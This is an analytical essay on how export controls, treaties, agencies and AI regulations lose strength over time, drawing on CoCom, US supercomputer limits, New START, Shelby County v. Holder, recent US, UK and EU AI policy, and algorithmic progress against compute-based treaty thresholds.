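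Western countries drafted rules without a veto within weeks of deciding to close CoCom and well before Russia joined the negotiations, so Russia's admission did not cause this change. *Pages 7-16 from FCO 177-1303* (2023), an archive's summary of a British Foreign Office file, describes a draft from December 1993 that left every decision to the government concerned. The Western countries seem to have wanted more freedom from one another, and particularly from the United States.

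### What supporters and critics said

The Clinton administration presented the change as a shift in focus to a new danger. Davis (1994), the State Department official responsible for the policy, told a Senate committee in *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World* that the United States faced "an entirely new set of threats and opportunities" and would continue to control exports. The main new worry was that countries such as Iraq would buy what they needed to build advanced weapons. Inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's weapons programmes were much further along than other governments had realised.

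Some critics thought the new arrangement would be too weak for this purpose. Two weeks before CoCom closed, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a warning by Henry Sokolski, who had directed a Pentagon office working against the spread of missiles. In *Proliferation*, Sokolski (1994) argued that officials were counting the trade they would gain from looser controls but not the military risks. He expected that Iran and North Korea would find it easier to obtain dangerous technology, and that Russia and China might sell it to them.

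Sokolski proposed that the new group name the countries that should not receive sensitive goods, forbid members to undercut one another by making sales that another member had refused, and have a way to expel members that broke the rules or threatened one another. The founding documents contained none of this. The United States proposed banning undercutting in December 1999, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it. A quarter of a century later, the group still had no way to expel Russia.

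These were good predictions of where the arrangement would be weak, but Sokolski did not want to keep CoCom unchanged. The Heritage paper conceded that, with no rival superpower threatening war, the West no longer needed to control as many technologies as tightly, citing low-powered personal computers as an example. The disagreement was mostly about how much to keep. Sokolski also urged Congress not to relax American law until the new group was operating. The same advice would apply to an AI agreement that governments wanted to replace with a milder one.

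In April 2000 Frank Gaffney, the president of another conservative think tank, complained that governments had replaced a fairly effective body with one "designed to fail" (Gaffney (2000)), and worried that such agreements could create a false sense of security. The same day, John Holum, a senior State Department adviser, told a Senate committee that the United States could not get its veto back. "Our allies simply would not agree to it," Holum (2000) said.

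The members had given up their vetoes when Russia looked like a future partner. The United States could have restored them only by persuading every ally to accept new limits on its own exporters, without a common enemy to justify those limits. The parties to an AI agreement could face the same problem if they gave up inspections during a calm period and the danger later returned.

### Dismantling or adaptation?

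Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, offer the best evidence that cooperation within CoCom did not depend on the Soviet threat alone. They compared members' behavior in 1985–89 and 1990–94 across six categories of cooperation and found an increase in every category, even as the Soviet bloc collapsed. They think the members had begun to see themselves as a community of liberal states, which gave them a reason to cooperate without a common enemy.

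The study is good evidence against the idea that cooperation collapses as soon as a threat fades. It cannot show that cooperation survived the loss of CoCom, because only the last nine months of the second period came after CoCom closed. Governments may also have found it easier to cooperate as the controls became less demanding.

Lipson concluded that security, commercial bargaining and shared ideas about proper behaviour all shaped the successor body, and that shared ideas mattered more than traditional theories would predict. Countries joined partly because responsible states had come to be expected to control dangerous exports. This helps explain why former members of the Soviet bloc were eager to join a body that restricted their own sales, though they also hoped for better access to Western technology. It explains less well why the new body was so weak, but commercial interests and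 resentment of American vetoes seem sufficient to account for that.

The members sensibly adapted the purpose and the lists to the changed danger. They stopped treating Russia as the target and turned to countries such as Iraq and North Korea, while keeping many of the old technical lists and procedures. But they also gave up the power to veto one another's sales, though that power would have been useful against the new targets too. A veto shared by 33 countries, including Russia, might have been unworkable. The original 17 could have kept one among themselves, but apparently few of them wanted to.

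For AI controls, CoCom's history supports the premise that controls need continuing political support, but not the stronger claim that success makes governments forget why they adopted them. Governments mostly remembered the reasons for CoCom's controls, and changed their policy because the world had changed.

### When supercomputers became ordinary

American limits on computer exports are a better test for complacency, because officials had to give reasons for each increase. Regulators required a licence to export computers above a certain level of performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They worried that other countries would use powerful computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes or direct battles.

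*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the limits rose. In the table, the figures for 1992 and 1994 give the general definition of a high performance computer, while later figures apply to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Starting point |
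| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military | Powerful computers were spreading and hard to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military | Old limits would hurt industry and national security |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Similar computers were available abroad |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Similar computers were available abroad |
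| January 2001 | 85,000 | No meaningful standard for control remained |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New servers would soon be widely available |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, but much of the increase was unavoidable. In 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. If the limit had never changed, a company would have needed a licence to send a desktop to its office in Shanghai. Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster, so a limit on single machines became easier to get around. Limits on the computing power used to train AI could go out of date in a similar way.

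A rough calculation suggests that the limit rose partly because chips improved and partly because policy loosened. By a common rule of thumb, the power of computer chips doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years. The limit rose about ten times as much as that. Most of the difference had appeared by 1996, when the government was abandoning Cold War rules. From 1996 to 2002, the rule of thumb gives a 16-fold increase. The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, which is not much more given that manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine. But the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold, because the government stopped setting a separate, lower limit for them in 2000.

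So the spread of ordinary computers explains most of the later change for civilian buyers but much less of the change for foreign armed forces. The government may have thought it could not tell the two kinds of buyer apart. In 1997, for example, a Chinese military research institute acquired an American supercomputer from a Hong Kong distributor that had no export licence. Even so, relaxing a limit because it is hard to enforce is different from relaxing it because the computers are harmless.

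Congress's audit agency, GAO, repeatedly found that officials had not done enough work to justify the increases. *Export Controls* (1998) reported that the 1996 decision relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that exports of such computers could not be controlled. The study also had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. *Export Controls* (2001) found the justification for the 85,000 limit inadequate too.

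The January 2002 increase is the clearest example. By law, the president had to tell Congress whether other countries could supply computers below the new limit, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The administration's report predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002), only one was making such a server. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply. The report also contained little about military uses.

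The State Department replied that the main conclusion was still right, because countries could build clusters instead. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine. Officials may well have been right that the limits were becoming unenforceable, but they were making the decision before finding out what they would be giving up. If they were complacent, it was in failing to check this, and they could still have sincerely believed that foreign armies were dangerous.

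Commercial pressure is at least as good an explanation. The Chinese market was small at first. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million worth of computers and components to China, about 3% of its worldwide computer exports. But industry representatives had told defence officials that China was the important market in the long term and that foreign competitors would take it if the export limits stayed.

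Congress resisted some of the loosening. Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* describes how the discovery of American computers in Russia and China prompted legislators to propose new restrictions. Sixteen IBM computers had reached the Russian laboratory that designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A 1997 law required exporters to give notice before selling powerful computers to countries like Russia and China, and the government to check on the machines afterwards. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing these rules.

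This suggests that visible failures can revive support for a control long after the enemy that inspired it has gone. But the revival did not restore the old limits, and officials struggled to carry out the checks. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that no longer needed a licence.

The United States also weakened the Wassenaar Arrangement, which it had helped to found. GAO noted that the government announced the 190,000 MTOPS limit without the agreement of Wassenaar's other members, and State Department officials feared this would make later agreements harder to reach. In December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that American rules now followed a Wassenaar revision, which raised the general control level from 28,000 to the same 190,000 MTOPS.

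### The former target gets a vote

Wassenaar's members cannot veto one another's sales, but they must agree unanimously on changes to the common lists, so a single government can block a new control. Russia, one of the countries that CoCom had existed to restrict, gained this power when it joined.

In the 1990s there was a reasonable case for admitting Russia, because it was a major arms exporter and leaving it out would have left a large gap in the group. Lipson also hoped that working with other governments would gradually strengthen newer members' commitment to controlling exports. That has not happened, at least with Russia. Lind and Mastanduno report that as relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the lists, kept selling sensitive goods to unstable places, and used information exchanges to gather intelligence.

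The problem became urgent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when governments also wanted to restrict new technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, adding a technology to Wassenaar's control lists can take up to three years, and any of the 42 members can block the addition. Expelling Russia would require a unanimous vote, including Russia's own.

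Other members began to adopt controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on 24 technologies and made it easier to export them to countries with equivalent rules. Eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, had already adopted or announced similar controls. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, an annual review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that in 2025 Russia's veto led more countries and the European Union to adopt controls that Wassenaar members had discussed but could not approve.

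These governments have rebuilt part of what they gave up in 1994, but without a veto over each other's sales. They also lack the common enemy that made a veto acceptable. China is now the main target of American controls, and Lind and Mastanduno point out that America's allies in Europe and Asia have less at stake in the rivalry with China and more to lose in trade. European governments are wary of any new group that openly targets China.

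Closing CoCom did not cause all these difficulties, since its members would probably have disagreed about China anyway. But a smaller successor would not have given Russia a say over Western export lists. Wassenaar has still lasted for 30 years, and SIPRI found no serious attempt in 2025 to dismantle it or the other export control groups. Wassenaar continues to make small updates, and several non-members follow its lists. An arrangement can evidently survive for decades after losing much of its ability to respond to new dangers.

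### New START and the return of rivalry

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, ended for nearly the opposite reason. It took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and let each inspect the other's bases. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the maximum it allowed.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding some of the information it had been sharing. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February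 2026 without a replacement.

Both governments still considered nuclear weapons dangerous. Russian leaders had made nuclear threats during the war, and American officials were worried about China's growing arsenal, which the treaty did not cover. Public indifference may have made it easier to let the treaty lapse, since far fewer people were campaigning for arms control than in the 1980s. But the main cause was distrust between the two governments, and reminding voters of the danger would not have removed it.

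An AI agreement between the United States and China would resemble New START more than CoCom. CoCom's members were allies who feared the same outsider, and they lost their reason for strict controls when it stopped being a threat. The United States and China would each be relying on its main rival to keep a promise. They might share a fear of losing control of AI, but a crisis over Taiwan could end their cooperation even if that fear had not weakened. The legislator at the 2040 hearing might then accept everything the agency said about the danger and still vote to leave the agreement, because China had just turned away a team of American inspectors.

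## How control arrangements are actually taken apart

The legislator at the 2040 hearing may never get to vote on leaving the agreement. A president could withdraw without the legislature's approval, a budget committee could halve the number of inspectors, or a new head of the agency could stop opening cases. Governments have often ended or weakened controls without repealing them. The United States and Russia let New START expire, Congress exempted many mid-sized banks from stricter oversight by raising a size threshold, and California stopped paying to maintain its mobile hospitals.

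### Eight routes

| Route | Who must act | Visibility | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody, unless supporters want to prevent it | High, if people know the date | Hard, because supporters need a new law or treaty |
| Formal withdrawal | One government, often just its executive | High | Possible, if the other members are still there and agree |
| Repeal | A legislature, or a president for an executive order | High | Hard for a law, easy for an order |
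| Budget cuts | A legislature, or an executive that withholds money | Fairly low | Money can return quickly, but experienced staff may not |
| Raised thresholds | A regulator, or legislators who pass an amendment | Low | Easy on paper |
| Narrowed mandate | A minister or the head of the agency | Fairly low | Fairly easy while the staff remain |
| Delayed application | A legislature or regulator | Moderate | Easy, since the rule applies on the new date unless someone delays it again |
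| Non-enforcement | Nobody | Very low | Easy in principle, but inspectors lose practice |

These ratings are rough and differ between countries. Expiry and non-enforcement stand out because opponents of the control don't have to do anything. If an AI law passed in 2030 lapses after ten years, its supporters have to win a vote in 2040 to keep it, when the public may have stopped worrying. A law with no end date stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to repeal it, so public indifference helps to keep it in place.

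Quietly weakening a control can also make it easier to repeal openly later. Suppose an agency carries out 1,000 inspections a year and finds a serious violation in 1% of them, or ten a year. A budget cut then reduces the inspections to 200, and the agency finds two violations. The companies are behaving as they did before, but anyone who looks only at the number of violations found will think that violations have fallen by 80%. A legislator could then cite the apparent improvement as a reason for repeal.

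A decision may be easy to reverse even though its effects are not. Congress could lower a threshold for AI training a year after raising it, but any dangerous model a company had trained in the meantime would still exist.

### How long American agencies last

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never disappear. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the American agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had disappeared. His method missed every agency both created and closed between those years.

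Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following 426 agencies from their creation in 1946 or later. By the end of 1997, the government had terminated 251 of them, or 59%. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article gives 62%.

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In most cases the work continued somewhere else. For example, when Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. So the share of controls that ended must be lower than 59%, perhaps much lower.

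The main danger to an agency was that its opponents would come to power. In Lewis's statistical model, an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action.

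Suppose an AI agency created by law has a 2% yearly risk of termination under a friendly president, a figure invented for illustration. Its chance of surviving eight years is then 85%. Under an unfriendly president, the yearly risk rises to 3.3% and the chance of survival falls to 76%. If the agency rests only on an executive order, the yearly risk under the same president doubles to 6.7% and the chance of survival falls to 58%. The comparison suggests that an agency's legal basis may matter at least as much as who is president.

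In this explanation, the people who failed to stop an agency's creation try again when they win an election, even if no one has forgotten the danger. Fading public alarm might make it easier for them, but Lewis did not test this.

British evidence is less clear. O'Leary (2015) studied the public bodies that a new coalition government marked for abolition or merger in 2010. Advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types to be on the list, and age also mattered, but political turnover made no significant difference. The study covered a single round of abolitions and mergers during a budget crisis, so its findings may be a poor guide to ordinary years.

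An AI agency might last longer than these figures suggest if both parties had voted for it after a scare. It might also fare worse, since few of the agencies in Lewis's data restrained an industry as rich as AI.

### How international organisations end

International organisations also end more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had ended within 20 years of their founding.

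Successors replaced 61 of these organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined other organisations. Member governments formally dissolved 58, and 48 faded away, which generally meant that they had shown no activity for more than ten years. Only four ended because a founding treaty expired. In total, about 20% of the 561 organisations ended without another organisation formally taking over their work.

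However, a successor can be much weaker than the original. CoCom's replacement by the Wassenaar Arrangement would appear as a succession in such data, even though the members lost their veto.

Worldwide organisations survived better than regional ones, and technical bodies better than most other kinds. Security organisations had the highest death rate, although this was statistically significant only when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted replaced and merged organisations as survivors. An international AI inspectorate would do technical work, such as counting chips, but governments would probably treat it as a security organisation. Many of the oldest survivors, such as the Universal Postal Union, provide their members with a useful service every day, while an AI inspectorate would mostly stop members from doing things.

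Importance seems to help international organisations survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds that governments dissolve them at a much lower rate than minor ones. But all these counts leave out purely bilateral arrangements. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni included only organisations with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat, so an AI agreement between just the United States and China would not be counted.

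### Alive on paper

An organisation can stay open and achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and classified 52% as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. A zombie still operated to some extent, but its output fell well short of its members' goals.

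Gray's 10% is much lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39%, but the two studies covered different organisations and periods, and Gray's category of zombies probably includes some that other researchers would call dead. An organisation's classification can also change over time. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic group founded in 1988, stopped meeting in 1994 and met in full again in 2012.

Gray argues that organisations stay active when they can attract talented staff and make decisions without constant interference from their members. An AI inspectorate could struggle to attract such staff because it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it inspects. After ten quiet years, an ambitious engineer might not want to join it at any salary. The inspectorate could then decline without any vote by its members, while still holding meetings and publishing an annual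 report.

An inspectorate that still exists but no longer inspects may be more dangerous than having none. If governments believe that somebody is checking the data centres, they have less reason to check for themselves. But an inactive inspectorate still has a legal basis and perhaps an office, so governments could revive it faster than they could negotiate a new one.

### How often governments leave

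Governments rarely leave international organisations. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* counts 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022 and finds no surge in recent years. About half the governments that withdrew later returned, and two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate changes. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) also describes withdrawal as a costly bargaining move that is often temporary.

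The United States may be departing from this pattern. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies, six of them formal organisations by Good Authority's definition. It had never left more than two formal organisations in one year.

An international organisation can survive the loss of a member. The working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members leave, but that the exit of a region's dominant power is associated with survival. Many of those powers later return, often after the organisation has reformed. A worldwide AI body might formally survive an American withdrawal, but it could hardly control the most capable AI without the country where many of the leading companies are based.

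The figures for treaties are similar. Helfer (2005) found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. At least one government had left 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945. The share was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the war, partly because governments had had longer to leave them.

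These low rates are only mildly reassuring. Many of the treaties cost their members almost nothing, whereas AI limits might cost them billions of dollars a year. Governments also often break a treaty or stop taking part in it without withdrawing, as Russia did when it suspended New START. On the other hand, some withdrawals were only administrative, as when a government left an old treaty because it had ratified a newer version.

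Most treaty exit clauses require only advance notice, typically two or three paragraphs long. Arms control treaties require more. Under the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, a government could leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, and it had to tell the other party what those events were. But the departing government decided for itself whether the events qualified. The United States used this clause to leave in 2002.

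If an AI agreement allowed withdrawal only in response to extraordinary events, ten years without a catastrophe would be an odd reason to leave. A government that had lost interest would have to cite something else, such as a rival's new data centre. Historians who later read the withdrawal notice might conclude that rivalry had ended the agreement, when the government's real reason was complacency.

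### *Shelby County v. Holder*

Courts can end a control too, even one that legislators have just renewed. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their voting rules. A formula based on data from the 1960s and early 1970s determined which places needed it. In 2006 Congress renewed the arrangement for another 25 years.

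In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, the Voting Rights Act formula that determined which places needed federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their voting rules. The majority held that Congress had relied on 40-year-old facts with no logical relation to present conditions. Black voter registration and turnout had risen enormously in the covered places. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that "today's statistics tell an entirely different story". Preclearance remained in the law, but without a formula it applied almost nowhere.

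Justice Ginsburg (2013), dissenting in *Shelby County, Alabama, Petitioner v. Eric H. Holder, Jr*, objected that the majority was treating the success of preclearance as a reason to end it. She compared dropping preclearance while it was working to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet" (quoted in Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting*).

The comparison assumes that the danger persists, and the justices disagreed about that. Ginsburg had evidence that it did, because the Justice Department had blocked more than 700 voting changes as discriminatory between 1982 and 2006. The majority replied that the record did not show the pervasive discrimination of 1965, and that Congress had not used the record to decide which places to cover.

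The majority also accepted that the Act had caused much of the improvement. But it worried that if supporters could credit every clean record to deterrence, no record could ever count against preclearance. The objection is fair, and an AI agency would face it too. Ginsburg's evidence of blocked changes partly answers it, because it shows officials trying to do what the law forbids.

The effects of the ruling are disputed. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024), which draws on nearly a billion voter records, finds that the turnout gap between white and nonwhite voters has grown nationwide since 2012, and faster in the places that had needed preclearance. The report compares those places with similar ones that had never needed it, and Votebeat (2024) says it attributes about half of the growth in the formerly covered places to the ruling.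 According to the National Low Income Housing Coalition, the report estimates that the gap between white and nonwhite voters there grew by about four points more than it would have with preclearance, and the gap between white and Black voters by about five.

Other researchers disagree. Komisarchik and White, who also used voter records, found no fall in Black or Hispanic turnout in the formerly covered counties, and Raze, using survey data, found no widening of the gap between Black and white turnout. Part of the disagreement may arise because the studies measure different things, since the gap can widen when white turnout rises even if Black turnout holds steady. Turnout is also an incomplete measure of harm. If a new rule makes voting harder but campaigners respond by driving more people to the polls, turnout may not change.

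Even in this unusually favourable case, with thousands of counties and several elections to compare, researchers still disagree about what removing the protection did.

The legal threat to AI controls is probably smaller than the case suggests. The Court was strict partly because preclearance treated some states differently from others and intruded on powers that states normally hold. A licensing law for AI companies would not raise quite the same problem. But legislators can follow the majority's reasoning without any constitutional doctrine, by asking whether a control is justified under current conditions that it helped to produce.

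### The American executive order on AI

Governments have already weakened some AI rules. These changes are a limited test of the argument about calm, because no handoff has taken place and AI was advancing quickly throughout the period. Still, the reasons for each change show what can weaken a rule before calm has had much time to affect it.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It told companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers the order's binding constraints on developers minimal. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

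The change of government is clearly the best explanation for the order's cancellation. The order had the weakest legal basis in Lewis's comparison, and the new president opposed it and had a Congress controlled by his own party. A period of calm explains little, because Trump had already promised in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, to cancel it. An AI disaster in 2024 might have made that promise harder to keep, but nobody can test this.

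Competition with China provided much of the public justification for removing AI controls. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Unlike a complacent government, one that reasons this way can accept that AI is extremely dangerous and still drop its own rules because it fears a rival's AI more. This argument becomes more persuasive as AI becomes more powerful, even though complacency becomes harder to defend.

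Abiri replies that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a brief advantage. That is a good answer to governments that want a long lead, but it won't persuade one that thinks a few months could decide the race.

Opponents of regulation have also lost some fights. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a large budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. State laws had defenders in both parties, and the proposal was visible enough for them to organise against it.

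### New names for the safety institutes

The United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, but it continued to test for cyber and biological risks.

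Under Lewis's definition, neither institute would count as terminated, since neither lost its organisation or moved. Whether they became weaker depends on the danger. The British institute's narrower focus weakened protection against discrimination by AI but may have strengthened protection against engineered pandemics. The American change is more worrying, because an institute that has to promote an industry's interests abroad may find it harder to say that the industry's products are unsafe.

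The American change came after a new government took office. A change of government is a weaker explanation for the British one. Labour had won power seven months earlier after promising to regulate the most powerful AI models, but Chatham House says the government focused instead on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment with that of the United States. Britain renamed its institute three days after Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Britain wanted to please Washington, and the institute had worked on security from the beginning.

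Neither institute could forbid a company to release a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that companies' voluntary commitments are what actually governs the most capable systems. A company can drop one by publishing a new policy, without using any of the eight routes.

### Delay and new powers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with different parts due to take effect over several years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2026 the member governments and the European Parliament agreed to move the main date for these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, with a later date for AI built into products such as machinery.

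There was a practical case for the delay, because the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late. But Chatham House describes a broader shift in the EU from safety towards competitiveness, and attributes it to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worry about slow growth. It reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million a year. The spending does not show that lobbying caused the delay, which the companies might have got anyway.

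A change of government explains less in the EU than in the United States. The 2024 election moved the European Parliament to the right, but the Commission president who proposed delaying the AI Act was the same one who had proposed the Act in 2021. The lack of a scandal, such as one over AI in hiring, may have contributed by making the delay easier to justify. However, officials mostly argued that the rules were hard to apply and bad for business, and seldom that the danger had passed.

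The rules for the most capable general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the controls imagined for 2030, became stronger on schedule while competition and lobbying were weakening other parts. They began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about these models, evaluate them and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

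Whether the EU's AI rules stay strong depends largely on enforcement. The Commission needs specialists who can evaluate the newest models, and it has to be willing to fine American companies despite Washington's objections. If it decides against fining them, it doesn't have to announce that decision, and its powers will remain in the law.

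## Why controls on AI get harder to keep up with time

The EU could let its AI rules weaken by not enforcing them, but a limit on the size of AI systems that anyone may train would protect people less each year even if inspectors enforced it perfectly. As methods and chips improve, developers need less computing power to build a system with a given ability. A dangerous system might be too large to be legal in 2030, but by 2035 developers might be able to build an equally capable one within the same limit.

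As chips improved, American officials kept raising their limits on computer exports. To keep a dangerous AI system out of reach, governments would instead have to keep lowering the limit, possibly while support for it was fading.

### MIRI's limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

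Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow for most secret projects. They would need only two weeks for 10²² FLOP.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using models like these but could not train new ones. The drafters set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and because they expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect.

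### Ten years of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If the requirement halves every h years, a capability that needs C₀ FLOP at the start needs

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

after t years. An older estimate from computer vision, cited by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts h at nine months, with a range from 4 to 25 months. At nine months, ten years contain 13.3 halvings and cut the requirement about 10,000-fold. A capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began would then take 10²⁰, a hundredth of what developers could use without telling anyone. One H100 at half speed could manage that in a little over two days. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the power of most home computers, so a home computer might need one to three weeks.

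If restrictions on research slow the halving of the compute requirement to once every three years, the requirement falls only tenfold in ten years, to 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size would still need the inspectors' approval, but a secret project with 16 H100s could finish it in about five months.

Recent estimates for language models are mostly faster than the nine-month rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the available estimates and arrives at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) expects about twentyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year when the data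 and model size stay the same.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Halving time | Cut over ten years | What took 10²⁴ FLOP then takes | Time for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (assumed, with research restrictions) | 3 years | 10-fold | 10²³ | 20 years |
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 18 months | 110-fold | 9 × 10²¹ | 10 years |
| 2.5-fold (computer vision) | 9 months | 10,000-fold | 10²⁰ | 5 years |
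| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 4.6 months | 60-million-fold | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 3.6 months | 10-billion-fold | 10¹⁴ | 2 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 2.8 months | 10-trillion-fold | 10¹¹ | 1.5 years |

The ten-year figures for the fastest rates should not be taken literally. An H100 performs 10¹⁴ FLOP in less than a second, and it is hard to believe that anyone will ever train a dangerous system that quickly. The last column is more useful. A hundredfold cut in the training compute a capability requires would bring it from the ban threshold down to the level where developers need not report anything, and at Epoch AI's rate that takes two years.

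The most recent estimate, Tadepalli's October 2026 average of four sources, is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year, almost exactly the old nine-month rate. But half of the average's weight goes to the cost of running models, whereas a training limit depends on the cost of training them.

The fastest estimates may also overstate the pace of progress under a treaty. They partly reflect distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. If a treaty stopped anyone from building stronger models, distillation could bring small models up to the level of the best existing ones, but probably not much further.

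### Whether a limit slows progress by itself

Much of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence, partly extrapolated from small experiments, that two changes account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more in larger training runs, so companies gained efficiency each year partly by spending more on compute.

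If that is right, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. In Tadepalli's account of the same research, better methods improved efficiency nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of that improvement was independent of scale. If only that part continued under a treaty, the required compute would fall less than threefold in ten years.

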